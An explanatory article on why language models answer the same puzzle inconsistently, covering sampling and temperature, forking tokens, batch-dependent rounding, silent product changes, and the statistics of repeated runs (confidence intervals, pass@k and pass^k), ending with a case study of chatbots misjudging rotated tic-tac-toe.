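# Why language models give different answers to the same simple puzzle

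## Why a chatbot can give different answers to the same question

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that combine such a model with a conversation window and usually some other software. If someone types the same question into several new conversations, the replies will be worded differently. The answers can also disagree, which is more surprising. A chatbot may solve a small puzzle in one conversation and fail it in the next. Users notice this most with new twists on familiar games and riddles, where the right answer looks obvious to a person.

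A *run* is one answer to a prompt (the text the user sends), generated without access to earlier answers. The *success rate* is the probability that a model answers a given prompt correctly in one run. A model gives *mixed answers* if it answers the same prompt correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. It makes a *stable error* if it gives the same wrong answer in all or nearly all runs. Someone who has seen only one wrong reply can't tell whether the model gives mixed answers to that prompt or makes a stable error.

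### From scores to words

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are short chunks of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may take three or four. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, a step called *sampling*. It then adds the token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model to get the next token. Apart from some rounding, discussed below, the same text produces the same probabilities every time, so the different answers come from the random draws.

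The conversion from scores to probabilities uses a formula called the softmax. If tokens A, B, C and so on have scores a, b, c and so on, then

p(A) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T) + e^(c/T) + …)

where T is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice more even when it is high and more concentrated on the likeliest token when it is low. Take a question with a one-word answer, where "yes" scores 5, "no" scores 4 and everything else scores so low that it can be ignored. At temperature 1 the probability of "yes" is e^5 / (e^5 + e^4), or 73%, which leaves 27% for "no". At temperature 0.5 the formula doubles both scores, the gap between them grows from 1 to 2, and the split becomes 88/12. As the temperature approaches zero the split approaches 100/0. Always taking the likeliest token is called *greedy decoding*, or temperature zero.

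Only the gap between the scores matters. With two candidates, the gap divided by the temperature equals the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and log-odds of zero mean an even split. The same calculation for other gaps gives these splits:

| Temperature | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51/49 | 62/38 | 82/18 |
| 1 | 51/49 | 73/27 | 95/5 |
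| 0.5 | 52/48 | 88/12 | 99.8/0.2 |
| Greedy | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

Temperature changes how often the leading answer appears, but not which answer leads. If "no" is correct in the example above, the model is right in 27% of runs at temperature 1, in 12% at temperature 0.5, and never under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model wrong more consistently. In the first column, greedy decoding always picks the leading answer even though the two are nearly tied, so a tiny change in the scores can switch the output completely.

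A second control, nucleus sampling or "top-p", drops unlikely tokens before one is drawn. According to AWS's *Request and Response*, a developer manual for Amazon's model-hosting service, the software for Claude models adds up the token probabilities, starting with the most likely, and drops the remaining tokens once the total reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold were 0.7, "yes" at 73% would reach it alone, and "no" would never appear.

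Ordinary chatbot users generally cannot see these settings, and developers are losing access to them too. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, tells its customers that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-p and the related setting top-k. Anthropic has withdrawn top-p and top-k for all models released after Claude Opus 4.6. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reproduces an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.1 because the model accepts only the default of 1. Advice to set the temperature to zero therefore no longer works for many of the models people use.

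Even a model that looks consistent may give some probability to other answers. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's models of the time on number sequences with more than one defensible continuation. For example, 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, by doubling, or with 7, by adding one more each time. Average consistency ranged from 67% to 82%, far above chance, and was higher in more capable models. Yet the token probabilities showed that the models usually still gave significant probability to continuations that conflicted with their answers. Those models are long obsolete, and most puzzles, unlike these sequences, have only one correct answer. In general, though, sampling can produce any alternative that still has some probability.

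### When the model writes out its reasoning

The yes-or-no arithmetic applies to a one-word reply, but chatbots now often write a lot before giving an answer. This is especially true of *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out intermediate steps first. The model draws each token separately, and its next prediction depends on the tokens already drawn. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all possible replies that end in it.

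Suppose the reply to a puzzle can open in two ways, with probabilities of 55% and 45%. Replies with the first opening reach the correct answer 40% of the time, and replies with the second reach it 95% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.95, or about 65%, though no single word in any reply needs to have a 65/35 split. Greedy decoding always takes the first opening and may well reach the wrong answer every time, even though about two thirds of sampled replies are correct. The greedy answer therefore need not be the most common answer among sampled replies.

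Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, found a very similar case in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They took one greedy reply to each question and, at every position, substituted each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%. They then let the model continue 30 times from each substitution and recorded the outcomes. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the greedy reply named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. From there on, the continuations converged on Mia Sara, while putting "Robin" in the same place led to completely different outcomes. The model's certainty about the answer rose from about 40% at the first token to about 100% at the last, so its final confidence mostly reflects the text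 it had already written.

Some forks occur in less obvious places. In one school-maths problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". Bigelow and colleagues detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of questions about joining the last letters of names, in 27% of school-maths problems, and in none of the questions about tracking a flipped coin.

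With only 30 continuations per alternative, some of the jumpiness was bound to be chance. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 continuations per alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions, and up to 1,000 on a few examples. They used two models of 8 billion parameters (small by current standards), one of them a reasoning model. Much of the noise disappeared. The mix of final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, then jumped at a few points. The 2024 paper's suggestion that a model is often one token away from a very different answer therefore holds at only a minority of tokens.

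It is less clear how to recognise those tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that only a minority of tokens in written reasoning carry much uncertainty, and calls these the "forking tokens". *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives a good reason to doubt that uncertainty identifies the forks: uncertainty about the next token mostly reflects choice of wording, since "so" and "therefore" can be equally likely and lead to the same answer. Its main example is a solution to a competition maths problem by the reasoning model OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. The researchers cut the solution at its 128 line breaks and had the model finish it 16 times from each cut. The chance of a correct answer moved by 25 percentage points or more at eight places, and later settled at 100%. Of ten places picked by next-token uncertainty, six came after the chance had settled. This is a single solution,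 but the paper's wider comparison, over eight combinations of model and test, also ranks uncertainty below methods that track the answer itself. The eight swings also suggest that the first fork in a long chain of reasoning does not always determine the answer.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so repeated runs should produce identical text. On real servers they often don't, because of how computers do arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of adding. Every score a model computes involves a huge number of additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example of the rounding problem. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 returns 0, because the 0.1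 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it cancels the two large numbers first.

The order of addition can change between two identical requests because servers save time by processing several requests together in a batch, and the chip's routines choose the order according to the batch's size. That size depends on other users' traffic, which is effectively random to any one user. As *LLM-42* (2026) describes, the same request can be batched with different requests on each run. The text of those other requests does not affect the answer, but their number can change the rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) identifies batch size as the factor that produces variation when a model runs on a single chip. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) pointed to the scheduling of the many parallel threads on a graphics chip, which affects the order of operations. Thinking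 Machines Lab showed that this explanation is incomplete, because the same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on the same chip gives identical results down to the last bit.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab replaced the chip's routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate test, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*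 (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on the same fix.

Rounding errors this small matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, so the greedy choice flipped. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, counted the flips in a very small model. Over 32,640 predictions, moving from a batch of one to a batch of 32 changed the top token 62 times, or 0.19% of the time. All 62 had a score gap below 0.05, which is the 51/49 column of the table above. In a companion test with 32-bit numbers, which carry far more digits than the more common 16-bit formats, they saw no flips.

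Even a 0.19% flip rate can affect many replies, because replies are long. If each token flipped independently at that rate, a 1,000-token reply would have only about a 15% chance of containing no flips. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's own test on school-maths problems, 53.8% of replies differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Training the model to widen the gap between its top two tokens cut that to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

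Answers vary most when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with each model always choosing the most likely next token. On a set of competition problems from 2024, the standard deviation of one small reasoning model's accuracy was about 9 percentage points. For the two models without reasoning training, it was under 2 points. The set has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems, but the spread was zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

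Responses with different text often still give the same answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, found that greedy reruns of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases. For a chatbot that samples at temperature 1, rounding is probably a minor source of disagreement compared with random sampling.

### Causes that belong to the product

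In their experiments, Faghih and colleagues keep the system instructions, tools, decoding settings and scoring fixed. The user of a consumer chatbot controls little of that. The company may send identical questions to different models or run them at different levels of reasoning effort. If the product has stored memory, it can add notes from earlier conversations to a new one, so the new conversation does not start fresh. The company also puts instructions the user does not see, called a system prompt, before the question, and can edit them at any time. If the chatbot can search the web, it may search one time and not the next, or find different pages on different days. The company can also replace or adjust the model without changing its name.

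These other causes are hard for users to distinguish from sampling. If a chatbot gives a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Thursday, the user may have been given a new model, or the same model may have sampled a wrong answer by chance.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) is a set of about a hundred short everyday tests. The researchers sent the same prompts to 16 models at the same hour from 17 to 31 August 2026, every day for most models and less often for the expensive ones. They used the developers' interface without web search, which ruled out several of the product-level causes. Scores still changed enough from day to day to alter the rankings. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on the 23rd and the 26th. The researchers interpret the fluctuations as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release.

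Sampling could account for much of this without any change to the models. The two OpenAI models averaged 73% and 72% over the period. Each test ran once per session, and with about a hundred tests and a success rate near 73%, chance alone can give a daily score a standard deviation of up to about 4 percentage points. The true figure is lower if a model always passes or always fails many of the tests. Two models one point apart would regularly trade places. The study found no steady upward or downward trend for any model, which is also consistent with sampling.

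Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also report possible evidence of a silent update. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between July 26 and 27, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. A two-day dip is weak evidence by itself, but they also cite a much larger shift from 2023, when GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

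### The same prompt, a rewording and a variant

Complaints about inconsistent chatbots often confuse three situations that have different causes. A person may send the same prompt twice and get two different answers, reword the question without changing its meaning, or change the question so that its correct answer changes too. The third case produces a *variant*, which is a puzzle made by changing the numbers, wording, objects or rules of a known one.

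If the prompt and the product stay the same, the scores stay practically the same, and differences between answers come mainly from the random draw. Rewording the question changes the scores. If it moves the log-odds between two answers from +1 to −1, a 73/27 split becomes 27/73, and the usual answer changes even though the question means the same thing. Faghih and colleagues compared the two effects by giving four models between 102 and 150 questions from each of three tests. They put each question in seven equivalent wordings, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?", and sampled five answers to each wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On a test of common misconceptions, answers from one small model, Qwen-3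 8B, disagreed 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time within the same wording. In the one exception, the model got only about 1% of its questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness. Someone who rephrases a question after a bad answer changes both the wording and the draw, so either could explain a better answer.

When a variant of a puzzle has a different correct answer, a model should change its answer too. The answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Canberra, and the answer to "What is the largest city in Australia?" is Sydney. A model that replied "Canberra" to both in every run would be consistent but wrong about the second. A model may repeat an error on a variant because it strongly favours the answer to the original puzzle, and more sampling will not remove that error. If the model gives mixed answers to the variant, the correct answer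 still has some probability, and only repeated runs of the variant can show how much.

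## What repeated runs can and cannot measure

### Estimating one success rate

When a model gives mixed answers to a puzzle, each run works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability p, the success rate. A tester cannot observe p directly, but the natural estimate is c/n, where c is the number of correct answers in n runs. With few runs, this estimate varies widely by chance. For example, a model with a 50% success rate will get seven or more out of ten runs right about 17% of the time.

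A *confidence interval* puts a range around the estimate. A 95% method is one whose ranges, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, contain the true p about 95% of the time. The textbook method takes c/n plus or minus 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is short for c/n. After ten correct answers in ten runs, this gives a range from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), whose title refers to the central limit theorem behind the textbook method, reports simulations in which such intervals missed the true value far too often on small tests. It recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs between

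(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

For seven correct answers in ten runs, that is (0.892 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 40% to 89%. So the model could be wrong more often than right, or right nearly nine times in ten. Other results give these ranges:

| Correct answers | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21–100% |
| 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
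| 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| 70 of 100 | 60–78% |
| 100 of 100 | 96–100% |

Ten times as many runs make the interval only about three times narrower, because the width shrinks with the square root of n.

The Wilson interval is not perfect either. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports coverage within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95% in most cases, but only 89% in the worst case, with 11 runs and a true success rate of 95%. A model with that success rate gets nine or fewer of 11 runs right about one time in ten, and the interval for nine of 11 stops just short of 95%, so those results produce intervals that miss the true rate. The Wilson interval is still a sensible default for right-or-wrong data, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses it after comparing methods on small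 AI tests.

A model that answers correctly ten times out of ten may still have a failure rate of up to 26%. If the failure rate is f, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is (1 − f)^10, which drops to 5% when f is 26%, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. (The table's lower limit of 72% for the success rate is slightly looser because it belongs to a two-sided interval.) For a larger number of runs, n, the bound is roughly 3/n, which is about 10% after 30 perfect runs and 1% after 300. This uncertainty affects any ranking built on ten runs per model, such as the test of 53 models on the car-wash question. The same bound applies to stable errors, so a model that fails ten times out of ten may still have a success rate of up to 26%.

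All of this assumes that the runs are independent and share the same p. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) warns that repeated runs can share hidden conditions, such as a common prompt template or stored results from earlier requests. Suppose a company sends a puzzle to a model with a 95% success rate on half of all days and to one with a 45% success rate on the other half. The long-run average is 70%, but ten runs on a single afternoon will estimate only one of the two rates, and the confidence interval will not account for the other model. Spreading the runs over several days helps, but it can also mix results from before and after an update.

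### Right at least once, or right every time

Two standard measures describe what happens when someone asks the same question k times. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of the k runs is correct. *pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all of them are. For one question and independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A success rate of 70% gives a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%.

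The first measure became popular for testing models that write programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model, on 164 small programming problems. On three example problems in the paper, a single attempt had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of passing the automatic tests. By the formula, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is nearly 100% for the second problem and 39% for the third. Across the whole set, the share of problems solved rose from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with 100. The best temperature also depended on k. For one mid-sized version of Codex, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

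Taking the best of 100 attempts makes sense if a program can check them all. Someone who asks a chatbot a riddle usually has no such check, so if one of three replies is right, they may not know which. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, partly solves this. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work where every attempt must succeed. In its test, a model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, and another model plays the customer.

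Calculating either measure from real runs takes some care. The obvious way is to put c/n in place of p, but this *plug-in* estimate is biased: on average over many experiments, it comes out too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. The standard estimators avoid this by looking at every possible group of k runs among the n that took place:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

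Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Ten runs contain 120 groups of three. If seven runs were correct, 35 of those groups are all correct and one is all wrong, so the estimates are 29% for pass^3 and 99% for pass@3. The plug-in estimates are 34% and 97%. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain that the pass^k estimates differ because the plug-in method in effect lets the same successful run count more than once within a group, as if each reuse were a new success.

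The unbiased estimator is awkward too, because it gives zero whenever there are fewer than k successes. With seven correct runs out of ten, it puts pass^8 at 0%, while the plug-in method gives 6%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests AI agents on office tasks with 20 runs per task, reports the plug-in version for this reason. The choice of estimator matters much less than the shortage of runs. If the success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%, pass^3 could be anywhere from 6% to 71%.

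### Why average accuracy does not settle reliability

Tests normally contain many questions, and their headline score is an average of success rates. That average does not determine pass^k, because p^k depends on how the successes are spread over the questions. Take three tests on which a model averages 90%:

| How the model reaches 90% | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 90% success rate | 99.99% | 66% |
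| Half the questions are always right, half have an 80% success rate | 99.9% | 70% |
| Nine questions in ten are always right, the tenth is always wrong | 90% | 90% |

The model in the first row can solve every question but may get any of them wrong on a given attempt. The model in the last row gets the same one in ten questions wrong every time and the rest right. They need different remedies, because extra attempts help the first model a lot but don't help the second at all. A tester who asks each question only once will measure about 90% accuracy in every row.

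Milletarì and Kundu therefore advise calculating pass^k for each question first and then averaging. Raising the overall accuracy to the power k is correct only if all questions are equally hard for the model, and the error can be large otherwise. In the original results from Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt. If every task had had a 61% success rate, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was about 25%, so the model must have completed a good number of tasks almost every time and others only rarely.

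Reporting both measures shows which situation applies. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance. In the table, the gap is 34 points in the first row and zero in the last.

### More runs or more questions

A test score has two sources of random error. The model might have drawn other answers to the same questions, and the testers might have picked other questions. Repeating the runs averages out the first and leaves the second untouched. For a test with N questions and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

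(B + W/R) / N

where B is the variance of the success rates between questions and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of a single question. The formula treats the questions as a random sample from some larger pool.

In the first row of the table, every question has a 90% success rate, so B is 0 and W is 0.09. In the last row, the model always answers nine in ten of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, so B is 0.09 and W is 0. With 100 questions and a single run of each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 3 percentage points in both rows. Running each question four times cuts it to 1.5 points in the first row but leaves it at 3 in the last.

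Real tests lie in between, and Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured where they fall. They tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, running each model five times per problem with each of two versions of the instructions. LeetCode's judging software marked the 15,840 answers. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repetition could make a difference on few of them.

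They used B and W to calculate the largest factor by which reruns can reduce the variance, 1 + W/B. Its median across models was 1.34, and it ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. Because the width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%.

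Testers can easily miss this if they treat every run as separate evidence, for example by counting five runs of 99 problems as 495 data points. Zhou and colleagues found that an interval calculated that way was about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. It was also about twice as wide as it should be for describing those 99 problems alone, since differences in difficulty between fixed problems are not random error. With properly calculated intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were too close to separate. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, pooling the runs similarly gave a standard error of 2.5 points when the correct figure was 7.3.

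Adding a problem costs more than repeating a run because someone has to write and check the problem. Zhou and colleagues estimate that five runs per problem would be the best use of a budget if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as one run. Even on a tighter budget, they recommend two or three runs per problem, since a single run cannot separate B from W.

Their ceiling is for one test at a temperature of 0.3, and they don't claim it applies to others. A higher temperature or more problems of middling difficulty would raise it. It also doesn't apply to comparisons between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined differences between models on many tests and found that they usually varied more between runs than between questions. Models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard, so on a shared test, much of the difference in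 difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, but the randomness of the individual runs does not. If a tester compares only overall scores from one run on the 164 programming problems from the Codex study, two models near 50% need to be about 11 points apart for a conventional significance test to separate them. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many runs reduces that to between 2 and 4 points.

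Wang's results also support the caution about temperature. In a test of predicting what short programs do, most of the variation was between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and between runs at 0.8, while the total variation stayed about the same.

More runs of a single puzzle always give a better estimate of a model's success rate on that puzzle, since there is no variation between questions. But they are little help in predicting how the model will do on the next variant. A thousand runs of one altered riddle can establish that a model fails it 30% of the time, but the tester has to try many different riddles to learn whether the model has trouble with altered riddles in general.

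### How far single runs can mislead

Codeforces, a website for programming contests, gives its participants ratings similar to those in chess, and AI developers often quote them for their models. The published rating for one version of DeepSeek-R1 was first 2,029 and later 1,530. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how much of such a difference can come from chance. They ran five models three times on the same eight contests, with the same settings. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third. The first and third runs differ by 349 points, and the rating formula predicts that a player with that lead over another will finish ahead about 88% of the time. DeepSeek v3.1's rating varied by 215 points, while Kimi K2's stayed within 29.

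The rating system magnifies small differences. DeepSeek v3.1's rating for one contest in the hardest division differed by 1,348 points between two runs because it solved one problem in one run and none in the other. A count of solved problems would have differed much less. The choice of contests also mattered. The same model was rated 2,070 in the second division and 948 in the fourth, though each figure rests on only two contests.

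Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, studied variation on individual questions by running 41 data-science questions from university courses 100 times each. They scored every answer on whether the model finished, whether the result was correct and whether its code worked, then measured how much the scores varied on a scale from 0 (identical every time) to 1 (an even split between full marks and none). GPT-4o's scores had a variation of 0 on easy data-preparation questions, 0.66 on medium ones and 0.81 on hard ones. The variation reached 0.99 on medium questions about drawing charts and 1.00 on hard questions about fitting predictive models, so a single run on those was about as likely to earn full marks as none. The experiments date from the first half of 2025, and Ni and colleagues do not claim that newer models are equally unstable.

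Evidence on current models comes from work on software failures. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, gave AI agents the records of 90 cloud software incidents and asked which component had caused each one. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol three times on every case. In one set-up the model worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in another it searched the records with database queries.

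With these two agents, Luna found the cause of 84% to 86% of the incidents in at least one pass. It had mixed results on 32% to 36% and succeeded in every pass on about half. The first figure is a direct measurement of pass@3, and the last is a direct measurement of pass^3. If all 90 incidents had shared Luna's average success rate of 69%, pass@3 would have been 97% and pass^3 would have been 33%, so here too the cases differed considerably in difficulty. Sol solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more of the incidents at least once, but it had mixed results on just 7% to 8%. The stronger model was mostly more reliable on incidents that the weaker one could already solve in some passes.

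Luna's three passes with Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76%. Because about a third of the 90 cases had mixed results, a single pass should have a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 points, and three passes should typically span about 6 points. The database agent's range of 66% to 71% is consistent with that. Codex's 14-point range is wider than sampling would usually produce, so the passes may also have differed in some other way, or these three may have been unusual. Someone who saw only one of the Codex passes could have ranked the two agents in the wrong order.

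Training can have the same effect as moving to a stronger model. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27B before and after additional training, on about 500 office tasks in five fields, including banking and insurance. The average success rate rose in every field, from 48% to 62% in banking support. The difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do.

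## Rotated tic-tac-toe: one transcript and the attempts to repeat it

In January 2025 Gary Smith, an emeritus economics professor at Pomona College and a longtime critic of AI hype, offered several chatbots a "new" game: tic-tac-toe on a board turned 90 degrees. This is the same as ordinary tic-tac-toe, because an empty 3×3 grid looks the same after a quarter turn, but the chatbots responded as if it were new. In August Smith tried GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, with a similar result. Readers who tried the puzzle on other models got answers ranging from the same enthusiasm to an immediate "exactly the same game". Hardly any two of these people ran the same test, so their results aren't a clear case of models giving different answers to the same puzzle.

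### The chess puzzle that came first

Smith built on a chess puzzle by Abhijit Mahabal, an engineer at Pinterest, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had forwarded. Smith's 2025 Mind Matters article, *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent*, reproduces parts of Mahabal's conversation with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time.

Mahabal proposed two changes to chess: bishops and knights trade starting squares, and they trade moves. The square next to each rook therefore still holds a piece that moves like a knight, and the next one in holds a piece that moves like a bishop. Every move in ordinary chess has exactly one counterpart in the new game. *Formal Game Grammar and Equivalence* (2021) calls such games "equivalent up to relabeling", meaning that they have the same structure once the names are translated. o1 missed this and described new complexity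 and tactics. At Hofstadter's suggestion, Mahabal then added a third change, resculpting the knights to look like bishops and the bishops to look like knights. Now the pieces also look normal on their squares, and only their names differ. After 28 seconds of reasoning, o1 produced 1,406 words of advice about pieces that supposedly looked and moved differently from the standard ones.

With only the first two changes, people would have some trouble because the horse-shaped piece now moves diagonally, so a warning about mental effort is correct. Once the third change is added, that warning is wrong. Many of the replies about tic-tac-toe include much the same warning, and it is wrong there too.

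### Why turning the board changes nothing

Number the rows from the top and the columns from the left, so that (1, 3) is the top right square. A quarter turn to the right carries whatever is in square (r, c) to square (c, 4 − r). It follows that:

- row r becomes column 4 − r, so the top row becomes the right-hand column;
- column c becomes row c, so the left-hand column becomes the top row;
- the diagonal (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) becomes (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1), and that diagonal becomes the first one.

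A player wins tic-tac-toe by filling any row, column or diagonal (Hamkins, 2025, *Tic tac toe and variants*). The rotation moves each of these eight winning lines onto another or itself, so a position is won after the rotation exactly when it was won before. This also holds for every position that can follow, so best play still leads to a draw. The same reasoning applies to the other rotations and the reflections of a square. *Group Actions on Winning Games of Super Tic-Tac-Toe* (2016) calls two games isomorphic if one of these eight symmetries (counting the one that leaves everything in place) turns the first into the second.

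The proof works even with marks on the board. Smith's version is simpler because the board is empty when it turns. Unless it has labels or a printed pattern, it looks the same as before, and the players have nothing to get used to. A quarter turn of a chessboard, however, swaps the light and dark squares. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, contrasted the puzzle on his blog with chess on a board whose colors are swapped this way, which might conceivably put players off.

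### The transcripts

Smith's January test had four messages. He said he wanted to discuss "90-degree tic-tac-toe", explained that the grid turns 90 degrees to the right, asked whether turning it right or left would be better, and asked which would be harder for expert players. Mind Matters' *Some Lessons From DeepSeek, Compared With Other Chatbots* gives the replies of o1, DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini Flash. The o1 replies match those in his earlier article word for word, so the January evidence is one conversation per model. Gemini's reply was the worst on strategy, which it wrongly described as significantly altered. The o1 reply mentioned that the gameplay might stay the same. The answers from o1, DeepSeek and Copilot to the last question were all that the left turn would be harder for experts.

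The August conversation, which Mind Matters published as a lightly edited transcript titled *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…*, used different wording. Smith began by saying he had invented a game called rotated tic-tac-toe. GPT-5 asked when the rotation happens, and Smith answered that the board turns once, to the right, before the game starts. GPT-5 correctly replied that this leaves the set of possible wins unchanged. It also suggested that the game could feel different psychologically and that players might misjudge edges and corners, although Smith had not yet asked about people.

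That reply also called the centre the strongest opening move. Futurism, a technology news site that helped spread the transcript, treated this as a mistake because corner openings supposedly offer a better chance of winning. Whether or not the board is rotated, every opening leads to a draw if both players play perfectly, so which one is strongest depends on the mistakes the opponent makes.

Smith then asked whether the rotation makes it harder for humans to play well. GPT-5 gave the key step of the proof, that every winning line maps to another winning line, but still answered yes. Its reasons were that people learn the game on "upright" boards, that they would need an extra mental step to find the corners and edges, and that handedness might matter. This is the clearest error in the transcript, because an empty grid has no upright position.

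When Smith asked for a ranking, GPT-5 put the right turn first as most confusing, then the left turn, then the half turn. It correctly explained that a quarter turn exchanges rows and columns while a half turn doesn't, and that a right turn moves the top row to the right-hand column while a left turn moves it to the left-hand column. But those rows are empty, so there is no horizontal threat for a player to reinterpret as a vertical one. The January chatbots had picked the left turn as harder than the right. Since the turns don't differ in difficulty, both orders presumably came from loose associations such as reading direction.

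At the end of the conversation, GPT-5 offered to draw the rotated boards and produced garbled pictures with misspelled labels. These are failures of image generation and add little to the evidence about the symmetry.

### How far the questions invited the errors

Announcing a "new game" implies that something about it is new. The request for a ranking goes further by assuming that the three turns differ. The question about human players is fairer because GPT-5 could answer "no", and it answered wrongly before seeing the request for a ranking. It had also made the psychological claim one reply earlier, without being asked. The leading questions can explain why GPT-5 made more errors, but only the opening announcement can have prompted the first one.

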